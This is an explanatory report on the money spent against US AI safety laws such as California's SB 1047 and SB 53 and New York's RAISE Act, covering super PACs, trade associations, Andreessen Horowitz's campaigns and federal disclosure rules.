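# Scrutiny of industry-funded opponents of AI safety regulation, and how it compares with scrutiny of safety philanthropy

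## The rules in dispute and what political funders must disclose

AI safety regulation requires the developers of the most capable AI systems to test those systems, report on them or limit the serious risks they pose. California and New York enacted such laws in 2025. Since 2023, technology companies, their investors and the associations they finance have spent heavily to stop such laws, weaken them or have the federal government override them. Foundations, wealthy individuals and the AI company Anthropic have paid for much of the campaign for these laws.

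Both camps have faced scrutiny, meaning reporting by journalists, research by watchdog groups, legal complaints, and questions or action by politicians. How far this scrutiny gets depends a good deal on disclosure rules. American law requires some kinds of political organisation to report donors' names and the dates of their donations, but requires very little of others, so the route a donor picks largely determines what outsiders can find out.

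### The state laws

The first large fight was over California's Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of advanced models to keep the ability to shut their models down and to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable for harm. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models and placed duties on firms that supply computing power for training.

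Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered models based on their cost and computation, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large system. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him for the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

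Exactly a year later Newsom signed a milder successor, Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), it mainly requires certain developers of large "frontier" models to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, disclose more about how they define and assess catastrophic risk, and report certain safety incidents to the state.

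New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after lawmakers had agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, she criticised the bill's broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

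The final act has the same thresholds as California's law. According to a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The catastrophes the act addresses are single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A large privately held developer must also tell the state who owns 5 per cent or more of it.

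Between 2024 and 2026, the state rules shifted substantially from liability and shutdown switches towards publishing and reporting requirements. Spending against them continued, with more of it aimed at federal policy.

### Federal preemption

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. For a company that dislikes the California and New York laws, preemption would override both at once, along with similar laws in any state that follows them.

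Congress came close to preempting state AI laws in 2025. Section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill, would have barred states and localities from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed it on 1 July 2025, by 99 votes to 1 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, reads the vote as a clear rejection but sees persistent pressure to centralise authority behind the proposal. That pressure has continued, and by November 2025 Republican lawmakers were circulating preemption language again, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

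President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without a statute. His executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge these laws in court, and cut states with "onerous" ones off from part of a federal broadband fund. A White House framework followed in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal regulatory schemes would override conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has contested each step, arguing that neither the president nor an agency can erase state law. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), which traces this sequence, still listed a court ruling among the things to watch for.

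The leading bill in Congress is harder to place on either side. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft in June 2026 that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and the House referred it to committee, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records.

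Much of the bill would go further than the state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes annual independent audits, licensed outside verifiers for the very largest developers, and a power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. In return, Section 9 would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The summary cites SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, SB 315, as examples of this kind of statute. Someone who favours preemption may therefore also favour a demanding safety law, so money spent promoting a national standard is not necessarily spent opposing safety rules.

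In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. On 19 November Trahan released a revised outline with what she calls floor preemption, under which state laws stricter than the federal one would remain in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Also in November, the National Governors Association asked Congress to leave states their authority over consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

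At the start of December 2026, SB 53 was in force, the RAISE Act was a month from taking effect, and no comprehensive federal law existed. The arguments had changed little. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a debate in which Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, warned that conflicting state rules fall hardest on small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines but opposes a broad override of state rules. He said of a three-year freeze, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

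### Who pays

Money against stricter state rules comes largely from Meta, which has its own committees for state races, and from the Leading the Future network of political groups, which is funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other technology investors. Trade associations funded by members' dues also lobby against these rules. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit with several allied political committees. Foundations and wealthy donors also support research and advocacy groups concerned with severe risks from AI. CNBC, in *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), counted at least $44 million that the Leading the Future and Public First Action networks had put into 40 House and Senate candidates by the end of June 2026. It also found the two networks' positions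 closer than the labels "pro" and "anti" regulation suggest. Leading the Future supports the final RAISE Act, although it fought a legislator who wanted a stronger version, and the head of Public First Action accepts preemption of state rules as part of a comprehensive federal law.

### The legal vehicles

American election law distinguishes gifts to candidates, which Congress may limit, from independent spending on elections. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the government may not restrict independent political spending by corporations and unions, reasoning that spending a candidate does not control cannot corrupt that candidate. Later that year, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court reasoned that gifts to a group that only spends independently cannot corrupt candidates either. That ruling led to the super PAC, a political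 committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must name its donors and may not coordinate with candidates. Its advertisements for or against a candidate are called independent expenditures.

Common Dreams' *'A Disaster for Democracy'* (2026) reports that the watchdog Public Citizen counts $1.58 billion of corporate spending on federal elections since 2010, nearly a third of it in the 2026 cycle, which still had four months left. Public Citizen campaigns to overturn *Citizens United*, but its count is probably too low because it leaves out dark money, which is political spending whose original donors nobody has to disclose.

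Eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure rules in *Citizens United*, and the majority expected prompt disclosure to let voters and shareholders judge who was behind a message. That expectation holds for only some of the routes below. The Lobbying Disclosure Act governs the first, the federal tax code and the Federal Election Campaign Act govern most of the rest, and California has its own Political Reform Act.

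| Route | Who may give, and how much | What becomes public | Filed with whom, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company lobbying | The company spends its own money, without limit | Spending per quarter to the nearest $10,000, bills and issues, lobbyists' names | House and Senate officials, 20 days after the quarter ends; states keep separate registers |
| Trade association, usually a 501(c)(6) nonprofit | Member companies, without limit | The association's own lobbying, income and spending; generally not what each member pays | Lobbying reports as above; annual return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), months after the year ends |
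| 501(c)(4) group, an advocacy nonprofit | Individuals, companies and other groups, without limit; election work may not be its main activity | Annual accounts without donors' names; independent expenditures; only those donors who gave for election spending | IRS, yearly; Federal Election Commission (FEC), within 24 or 48 hours for larger advertisements |
| Federal super PAC | Individuals, companies, unions and nonprofits, without limit; not foreign nationals or federal contractors | Every donor of more than $200 a year, and the committee's spending | FEC, monthly or quarterly in an election year; larger advertisements within 24 or 48 hours |
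| Political organisation reporting to the IRS (a "527") | Individuals, companies and other groups, with no federal limit; state limits may apply | Donors of $200 or more a year; payments of $500 or more | IRS, monthly or quarterly in an election year |
| California committee | Individuals, companies and other groups, without limit if it only spends independently | Donors of $100 or more; the largest donors' names in the advertisements themselves | State election officials, twice in the weeks before a general election; some large late items within 24 hours |

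A hypothetical case shows how these rules affect a voter. Suppose an AI developer commits $10 million on 1 September 2026 to fighting a strict safety law, and a voter starts looking into the money on the last weekend before the 3 November election.

If the developer spends the money on its own federal lobbyists by the end of September, it must file a report by 20 October that shows voters its name, a total of about $10 million and the bill numbers. The form does not require the company to state whether it supported or opposed the bills, and the total mostly excludes advertising aimed at the public. The filings are still useful. The reform group Issue One used them to calculate that OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million on lobbying in 2025, a figure reported in WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*.

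If the same $10 million goes through a trade association, the public can see almost nothing of it. The association reports its total lobbying spending in October, with no breakdown by member. If it uses the calendar year, its 2026 tax return is due in May 2027, or November 2027 with an extension, and it may leave members' names off the public copy. The exception is that lobbying reports must name any member that both pays more than $5,000 towards the lobbying in a quarter and takes an active part in directing it.

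A 501(c)(4) group hides the developer nearly as well. If the group buys an advertisement against a candidate for Congress, voters can learn the group's name and the ad's cost within a day or two, but not where the money came from unless the developer gave it for election spending. The group may also pass money to a super PAC, which then lists the nonprofit as its donor. In a small example from the safety side, one of the super PACs allied with Public First reported $50,000 from Public First Action, according to federal filings cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, and the public knows of Anthropic's $20 million because Anthropic announced it.

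If the developer instead gives directly to a super PAC, the committee must name it in a report due by 20 October at the latest, and voters can read the report online that evening. But the last report before the election only covers the period up to 14 October, so if the developer waited until the 15th to give, its name would not come out until 3 December, a month after the vote. A 527 organisation files on a similar schedule, but its reports go into an IRS database that few voters have heard of. If it leaves donors out, it owes tax on the undisclosed sums.

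The California committee is the most open of the six. It would list the gift in a statement due on 24 September, or within a day if it existed mainly to influence one race or ballot measure. Its advertisements would have to name its top donors of $50,000 or more, up to three, so voters might learn of the developer from the advertisements themselves.

A donor who picks a route with less disclosure may have reasons other than secrecy. A 501(c)(4) group can lobby and run issue campaigns all year, and a trade association gives a company allies and staff. Still, the donor's choice of route can determine whether the source of $10 million becomes public within weeks or stays anonymous permanently.

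### Fairshake, the model

Even full disclosure informs only the voters who look for it. A federal super PAC must put its own name on an advertisement but not its donors' names, and the advertisement can be about any subject. The cryptocurrency industry's 2024 campaign relied on this freedom to choose the subject.

Fairshake is a super PAC funded by crypto companies and investors. It and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times. CNBC gives $200 million for the 2024 elections but doesn't say what that includes, so the lower figure is safer. The group backed candidates of both parties, and its advertisements focused on whatever was likely to sway voters in a given district, seldom on digital currency.

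It first spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a progressive Democrat who lost the primary for a California Senate seat. It also backed the challengers who beat two sitting House Democrats, Cori Bush and Jamaal Bowman, whom an industry group rated among the harshest critics of digital assets. It spent the most, $40 million, to help a Republican unseat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic who led the Senate Banking Committee.

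Fairshake's side won 52 of the 61 races in which it spent at least $100,000. Only twelve of those wins came in battleground contests, and a fund that often backs likely winners will have a good record whether or not its advertisements work. The next Congress passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. CNBC presents the law as a result of the spending, which is plausible but hard to prove. Fear of such spending may have had more effect than the victories themselves. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants tougher AI rules, told the Los Angeles Times that members of both parties were scared the model would be repeated.

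Leading the Future set out to repeat Fairshake's approach. It has one affiliate for Republican races and another for Democratic ones, and its plan includes advertisements on jobs and immigration that need not mention AI. Josh Vlasto, one of its strategists, also handles communications for Fairshake. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who fund Leading the Future, together gave Fairshake $23.8 million in 2025.

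Unlike Fairshake, the AI version faces opponents funded by a large company in its own industry. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helped found Public First, said the attempt to "replay the crypto battle" had obliged his side to raise its own money.

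## Trade associations and industry coalitions

Trade associations let companies oppose a bill without putting their own names to the objection. Technology companies lobbied legislators through them long before any of those companies paid for an AI super PAC. When a California committee last took up SB 53, in September 2025, every witness against the bill spoke for an association rather than an individual company.

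### How a company's objection becomes an association's

Companies pay dues to an association, which generally does not have to itemise them in public. Even a published membership list does not show which members provide most of the funding.

Members' policy staff typically discuss a bill in a committee or working group, and the association's staff then settle on a position that most members can accept. No law requires these discussions to be disclosed to the public. The same letter can represent a company that dislikes one clause, a company that opposes the whole bill and a company with no view.

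A trade group's letter is usually the first document that outsiders can read. In requesting a veto of SB 1047, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its co-signers agreed that efforts to promote AI safety were "critical" but objected to the bill's liability rules, shutdown requirements and customer checks. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) asked Newsom to veto SB 53 and four other AI bills if they reached him unchanged. Such letters show who signed, but not who drafted them or which member raised which objection.

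SB 53 is a good example of how little testimony there can be. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* recorded no timely opposition when the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Senator Wiener then added safety duties based on a report the governor had commissioned. By July 2025, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and CalChamber was working on it with a coalition of technology trade bodies, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

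At the hearing on 11 September, CalChamber's representative told legislators the group still opposed the bill unless they amended it, and referred them to its letter for the reasons. Representatives of TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress each endorsed her comments in a sentence or two. The transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), records a vote of 12 to 1 for the bill.

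By then the associations had gained a good deal. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators had dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They had also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some kinds of incident report to cases of actual harm.

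The analysis doesn't identify which organisations asked for which of these changes. In an investigation supported by a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, the San Francisco Public Press (2026) requested documents on Wiener's contacts with industry. Wiener did not respond, and legislative officials declined to release any documents because California's open records law for the legislature exempts lawmakers' correspondence. Lobbyists may not be solely responsible for the changes, however. Adam Billen of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the committee that the final amendments resulted from negotiations with both the governor's administration and outside parties.

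Advertising is the last and most expensive step, and associations save it for bills they particularly want to stop. TechNet says it launched a campaign in September 2025 against AB 1064, another California AI bill, which Newsom vetoed. An online advertisement carries the name of the group that bought it, and Meta's public archive gives ranges for its cost and audience size, but neither lists the members whose dues paid for it.

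### The main bodies and their positions

The groups below are among the most active on AI safety bills. "Oppose unless amended" is a formal position in California. It means an association would drop its opposition if legislators made the changes it wants.

| Body | Members or backers | Position on record |
|---|---|---|
| California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) | Businesses from across the state's economy | Sought a veto of SB 1047; opposed SB 53 unless amended; wants new rules to conform to national standards |
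| TechNet | Technology companies | Opposed SB 53 unless amended |
| CCIA | Technology companies | Opposed SB 53 unless amended; favours one federal rulebook |
| Chamber of Progress | Partners include OpenAI and Apple | Opposed SB 1047 and SB 53 |
| NetChoice | Internet companies | Published a joint letter seeking a veto of SB 1047 |
| AI Alliance | Meta, IBM, Intel, Oracle and others, with many universities | Opposed SB 1047 and the RAISE Act |
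| Tech:NYC | New York technology companies | Lobbied against the RAISE Act |
| American Innovators Network | Andreessen Horowitz, among others | Advertised against the RAISE Act; wants a federal framework |

The objections changed along with the bills. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* recounts that in 2024 the Chamber of Progress and others warned that SB 1047's liability rules would stifle small companies. They also warned that developers could go to jail when others misused their products, a claim Transformer considers misleading. NetChoice (2024) published a joint letter with a more basic complaint, that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

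SB 53 had no comparable liability rules, so its critics warned instead of fifty different state regimes. The American Innovators Network said in *“Little Tech” Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025) that it shared the bill's aim of transparency but that rules "at the model level" would create a patchwork and hurt small firms. This is an odd objection to SB 53, which exempts small firms from its heavier duties.

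A company's membership in a trade association is a poor guide to its position on AI safety regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagree about state safety laws, yet both belong to the Data Center Coalition, which lobbies for the data centers both companies need.

### How much lobbying concerns AI

Researchers count AI lobbying by searching federal disclosure reports for keywords. For Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched House filings for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and data centres. They found that 3,570 people, or 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on at least one of these subjects in 2025, up from 1,332 people in 2022. The number of clients rose from just over 300 to more than 1,000.

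The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Many lobbyists work for several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 per cent of the pairings, and unions, universities, advocacy groups and other nonprofits accounted for the rest.

OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks political money, counted fewer clients than Public Citizen. Its analysis, which Truthout republished as *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, found 774 organisations that lobbied on AI in 2025. Public Citizen's count is probably higher partly because its search also covered data centres and self-driving cars.

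Neither Public Citizen's count nor OpenSecrets' measures opposition to safety laws. Public Citizen's list of leading clients includes Netflix, Walmart and the American Hospital Association, and OpenSecrets found that Lockheed Martin had reported AI in the same line as hypersonic missiles and the F-35 aircraft. Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Their numbers can't establish that, because lobbying reports don't record which side of a bill a lobbyist was on and the totals include groups that want stricter rules.

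The dollar figures are even less reliable. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) put the AI-related income of outside lobbying firms at almost $92 million for the first three quarters of 2025. Its search terms included "AI", "big data" and "robotics", and its total left out what companies spent on their own lobbyists. If a client hired a firm to work on AI, taxes and trade, the whole fee could count, because firms don't have to divide their income by issue.

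Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) gives a record $130 million for the whole of 2025, which fits the earlier figure reasonably well. The figure for the first quarter of 2026 in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) fits less well. It is more than $53 million, up 36 per cent on a year before, which would put the first quarter of 2025 at about $39 million. That would leave only $53 million for the following two quarters together, although this lobbying was supposedly growing fast. The method or the search terms may have changed, so the figures shouldn't be combined to show a trend.

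The filings also omit some people who lobby. As GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* explains, federal law doesn't count someone as a lobbyist for a client if, over a three-month period, lobbying takes up less than 20 per cent of the time they spend working for that client. An executive who flies in to see a senator may therefore never be named in them.

Totals for single companies are more reliable, although they cover every issue a company lobbies on. Anthropic spent $3.1 million on federal lobbying in 2025, slightly more than OpenAI's nearly $3 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter of 2026. Meta spent more than either. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit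 Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in lobbying that quarter by eleven large technology companies and their associations. Anthropic, the company most closely tied to the campaign for safety laws, is thus a substantial lobbyist, but it spends far less than the established technology industry.

### The American Edge Project

Some coalitions turn out to have been founded by a single company. The American Edge Project, an advocacy nonprofit set up in late 2019, campaigned against regulation of American technology companies. When The Washington Post first wrote about it in 2020, a consultant to the group described Facebook, now Meta, as one of "a diverse set of stakeholders". But tax records later showed that Facebook alone had founded the group, with one gift of $4 million, according to The Washington Post's *Facebook-funded American Edge waged a war against regulation*.

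Viewers could not have learned the group's purpose from its early advertising. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* found that the group's first advertisement, in August 2020, celebrated technology for keeping people connected during the pandemic and mentioned no policy. The group later played a prominent part in the fight against stricter antitrust laws.

The group turned to AI in 2024. According to calculations from Meta's archive in Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*, it spent $150,000 to $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook advertisements between February and June. Between 6 and 7.5 million people saw them. The advertisements warned that regulation would hurt small businesses and let China overtake the United States. Many asked readers to send their representatives a prepared letter against "anti-innovation legislation", without naming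 a bill.

Transformer used tax records and earlier CNBC reporting to trace $38 million from Meta to the group in its 2019 and 2020 financial years. In the 2021–22 financial year, the group received another $47.5 million from a source the law allowed it to keep anonymous. Meta is an obvious guess, but the tax return doesn't confirm it. That return was the latest available when the AI advertisements ran, so a reader who looked up the group in mid-2024 couldn't find its income for the year of the campaign.

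The group's chief executive, Doug Kelly, told the Post that its website had displayed Facebook's name prominently since launch. He compared the omission of Meta from its advertisements and articles to the absence of Amazon's name from the Post's front page. The comparison is poor because Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, owns the newspaper personally, and the Post discloses this in its articles about Amazon. Kelly defended the AI campaign to Transformer as a warning about Chinese competition and did not address the question of funding.

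### The AI Alliance and the RAISE Act

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than fifty other companies, universities and foundations (Weiss, 2023, *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*). The alliance promotes open development, in which companies release their models for others to use and modify. In June 2025 it wrote to New York legislators that the RAISE Act was "unworkable", and that autumn it made the argument publicly.

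Its advertisements, titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth", began on 23 November, while Governor Hochul was deciding what to do with the bill. They cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people, according to *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025), a Verge article that drew on Meta's archive.

The AI Alliance makes a serious argument on its campaign page that developers can't foresee or control every use of a model they release openly. Yet the bill forbade releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm and required developers to report within 72 hours if someone gained unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. The Alliance is less careful about whom the bill covered. The page's main text says the bill applied to developers who spent more than $5 million on computing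 for a frontier model or a smaller model derived from one, but a footnote gives the threshold for a frontier model as $100 million, and $5 million only for derived models.

The alliance's members included New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Louisiana State, Notre Dame and the engineering schools of Yale and the University of Pennsylvania. Field asked them whether they knew about the campaign. Only Northeastern replied, and it gave no comment before publication. The universities may have been unaware of the campaign, indifferent to it or in agreement with it. But they had little direct reason to fight the bill, which exempted colleges and universities doing academic research. This exemption was even criticised on the campaign page for ignoring the dangers of academics' models.

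Field also lists partnerships that some of the universities have with OpenAI and Anthropic. These are weak evidence about the campaign, since neither company is among the alliance members named in the article.

The alliance got much of what it wanted. *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (Route Fifty, 2025) reports that Hochul had proposed replacing the entire bill with the text of California's weaker law, and that legislators then bargained some stricter measures back in. The final version dropped the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk and cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent. It is impossible to say how much the advertisements contributed to this, and $25,000 is a small sum in New York politics. The American Innovators Network spent more than $100,000 on its own advertisements against the bill and sent text messages to New Yorkers. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who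 co-wrote the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that he had felt heavy pressure from venture capitalists, and named Andreessen Horowitz and industry groups.

During the lobbying, Tech:NYC president Julie Samuels and Ron Conway, an investor who backs Leading the Future, helped Hochul raise campaign money in San Francisco, the Public Press notes, citing The New York Times. The bill's supporters also raised money for her. In October, while the bill awaited her decision, its other author, Alex Bores, co-hosted an event attended by AI experts and software engineers that raised nearly $250,000 for her re-election.

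### The charge of private opposition

Critics of the American Edge Project, especially the Tech Transparency Project, accuse Meta of using it to fight regulation while presenting itself as cooperative. The broader charge is that associations let companies privately oppose regulation they publicly endorse. Proving this would require an example of a company that publicly supported a bill while paying an association to work against it.

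The AI companies' record on these bills doesn't supply a clear case. The Chamber of Progress, which counts OpenAI among its partners, opposed SB 53, but OpenAI was open about its own view. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* describes a letter in which the company told Newsom that AI developers should have to comply only with federal standards. Meta's president of global affairs at the time, Nick Clegg, warned governments that regulation could stifle innovation, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, publicly opposed rules for general-purpose models. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and sent a lobbyist to the September hearing to say so. It had spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill, and the changes it asked for are not public.

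The companies' silence is easier to document. At that hearing the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener, "Why aren't the large platforms taking a position on this legislation?" He answered that he couldn't speak for them. When the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act, OpenAI, Google and Meta did not respond to a request for comment, according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. Companies had also publicly promised to test their models and report on safety, while associations opposed a bill that would have held them to those promises. A company can consistently prefer a voluntary commitment to a legal duty, but if it leaves its association to oppose the legal duty, it gets credit for the promise and avoids questions about the opposition.

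The associations can reply that they sign their letters, testify under their own names and in many cases list their members. Representing members normally involves combining their views into one position, and supporters of regulation do this too. Three advocacy groups jointly sponsored SB 53, with support from a coalition of unions and civil society organisations. This is a fair answer to the claim that associations conceal their opposition, but a weaker one on money, because a list of members doesn't show who paid for a campaign. It also doesn't show whether the members agreed. Nine academic institutions were listed as members of the AI Alliance while it campaigned against the RAISE Act, and none of them would tell a reporter whether they had known about the campaign.

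## Andreessen Horowitz's campaigns against AI bills

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) opposed state AI bills under its own name, while many technology companies left that to their trade associations. In 2024 it published letters, a podcast and a website against California's SB 1047, so anyone can compare its claims with the bill.

### What the firm stands to gain or lose

A venture capital firm raises money from institutions and wealthy people, buys shares in young companies, and profits when those companies go public or are sold. Most start-ups return little, so a fund depends on a few that grow enormously. A law that slowed the most valuable AI companies could cost the firm a lot, even if it didn't apply to most of the companies the firm funds.

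Jaikumar Ramaswamy, chief legal officer of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), wrote in the firm's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that it had over $35 billion in committed capital and that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI development firms. The firm also owns a stake in OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

In January 2026 the firm announced that it had raised another $15 billion. The largest new fund, at $6.75 billion, is for growth investments, usually in bigger, older start-ups. Two funds of $1.7 billion each are for applications and infrastructure (Axios, *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds*, 2026). In *Why Are We Here?* (2026), co-founder Horowitz claimed that the firm had raised over 18 per cent of all American venture capital in 2025. Axios gives the national total as $66.1 billion, which would make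 the firm's share about 23 per cent. Horowitz's figure fits if he left out $3 billion for what the firm calls "other venture strategies".

Among these holdings, safety duties for the largest models would fall on OpenAI and any start-up that trains a model of that size. Liability for released models could hurt the larger group of start-ups that build products on free models, because the companies that release those models might stop. Compliance also costs more, relative to income, for a company with no lawyers on its staff. But a law that burdened only the largest companies could help the start-ups that compete with them, so SB 1047's effect on these holdings depended heavily on whether it actually covered small companies.

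### The firm's case

The firm presents itself as the defender of start-ups, which it calls "Little Tech". *The Little Tech Agenda*, by the firm's founders Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), argues that large companies use their influence over government to obtain rules that new competitors cannot meet, which is known as regulatory capture. Only one line in its list of complaints concerns AI. Others concern a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains and regulators who stop big companies from buying start-ups, both of which directly affect investors' returns.

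The founders also announced that they would support politicians who backed Little Tech and oppose those who opposed it, regardless of party or any other issue. The firm's later gifts to the super PAC Leading the Future are consistent with this rule.

The firm's main principle on AI is that the law should punish harmful uses rather than regulate the models. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024), a partner at the firm, called for "zero liability at the model layer". He considered models neutral tools, like databases, and compared the bill to holding a carmaker liable for an accident in a car the driver had modified. Ramaswamy added that federal law already makes it a crime to build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks.

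This argument works best for fraud or deepfakes, where the police may find a culprit and the damage is limited. It works less well for a biological weapon, because punishment comes after the deaths, and it doesn't address a model that causes damage without anyone asking it to. SB 1047 covered both cases. Midha thought it highly unlikely that a model would go rogue and described such concerns as largely science fiction.

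Like the AI Alliance, the firm defends the open release of models, often called open-source AI. Midha doubted that modern AI would exist without openly published research. In a joint statement, a16z said that open models narrow the gap between large institutions and "scrappy upstarts" and let outsiders review them continually. Ramaswamy noted that regulators can also examine them more easily. He described the firm as a leading investor in open-source developers, so its principle matches its financial interest on this issue.

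By September 2025 the firm was paying more attention to which government should make the rules. Perault and McCune, who run its AI policy and government affairs, discussed how federal and state governments should divide the work in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (2025). A start-up that sells software nationwide has an obvious reason to prefer one set of rules to fifty, and that reason is stronger for an investor in a hundred such companies.

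### The campaign against SB 1047

The California Senate passed SB 1047 in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1 (Fortune, 2024). Groups representing the largest technology companies had opposed the bill since February, but start-ups and their investors became vocal only around the time of the vote, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*.

In June, Midha said that founders and investors felt "blindsided" and urged Californians to call their Assembly members. The firm set up a website, stopsb1047.com, where it claimed that the bill would let China take the lead in AI and provided a form letter to send to legislators. It also warned in an open letter that the bill would stifle open-source AI. Y Combinator, which trains and funds start-ups, organised a separate letter in which founders claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate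 misuse of their software.

Andreessen Horowitz also hired one of Governor Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and encouraged senior politicians to criticise the bill, according to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, a commentary strongly critical of the firm.

Senator Wiener, the bill's author, replied to both investors on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He pointed out that he had released an outline in September 2023 and that Y Combinator was among the first he had asked for comments. This makes the complaint of being blindsided hard to accept, at least from Y Combinator. He asked both investors for detailed proposals and wrote that he had received none. Ramaswamy answered in fourteen pages on 2 August, urging Wiener to reconsider the criminal penalties but offering no alternative wording.

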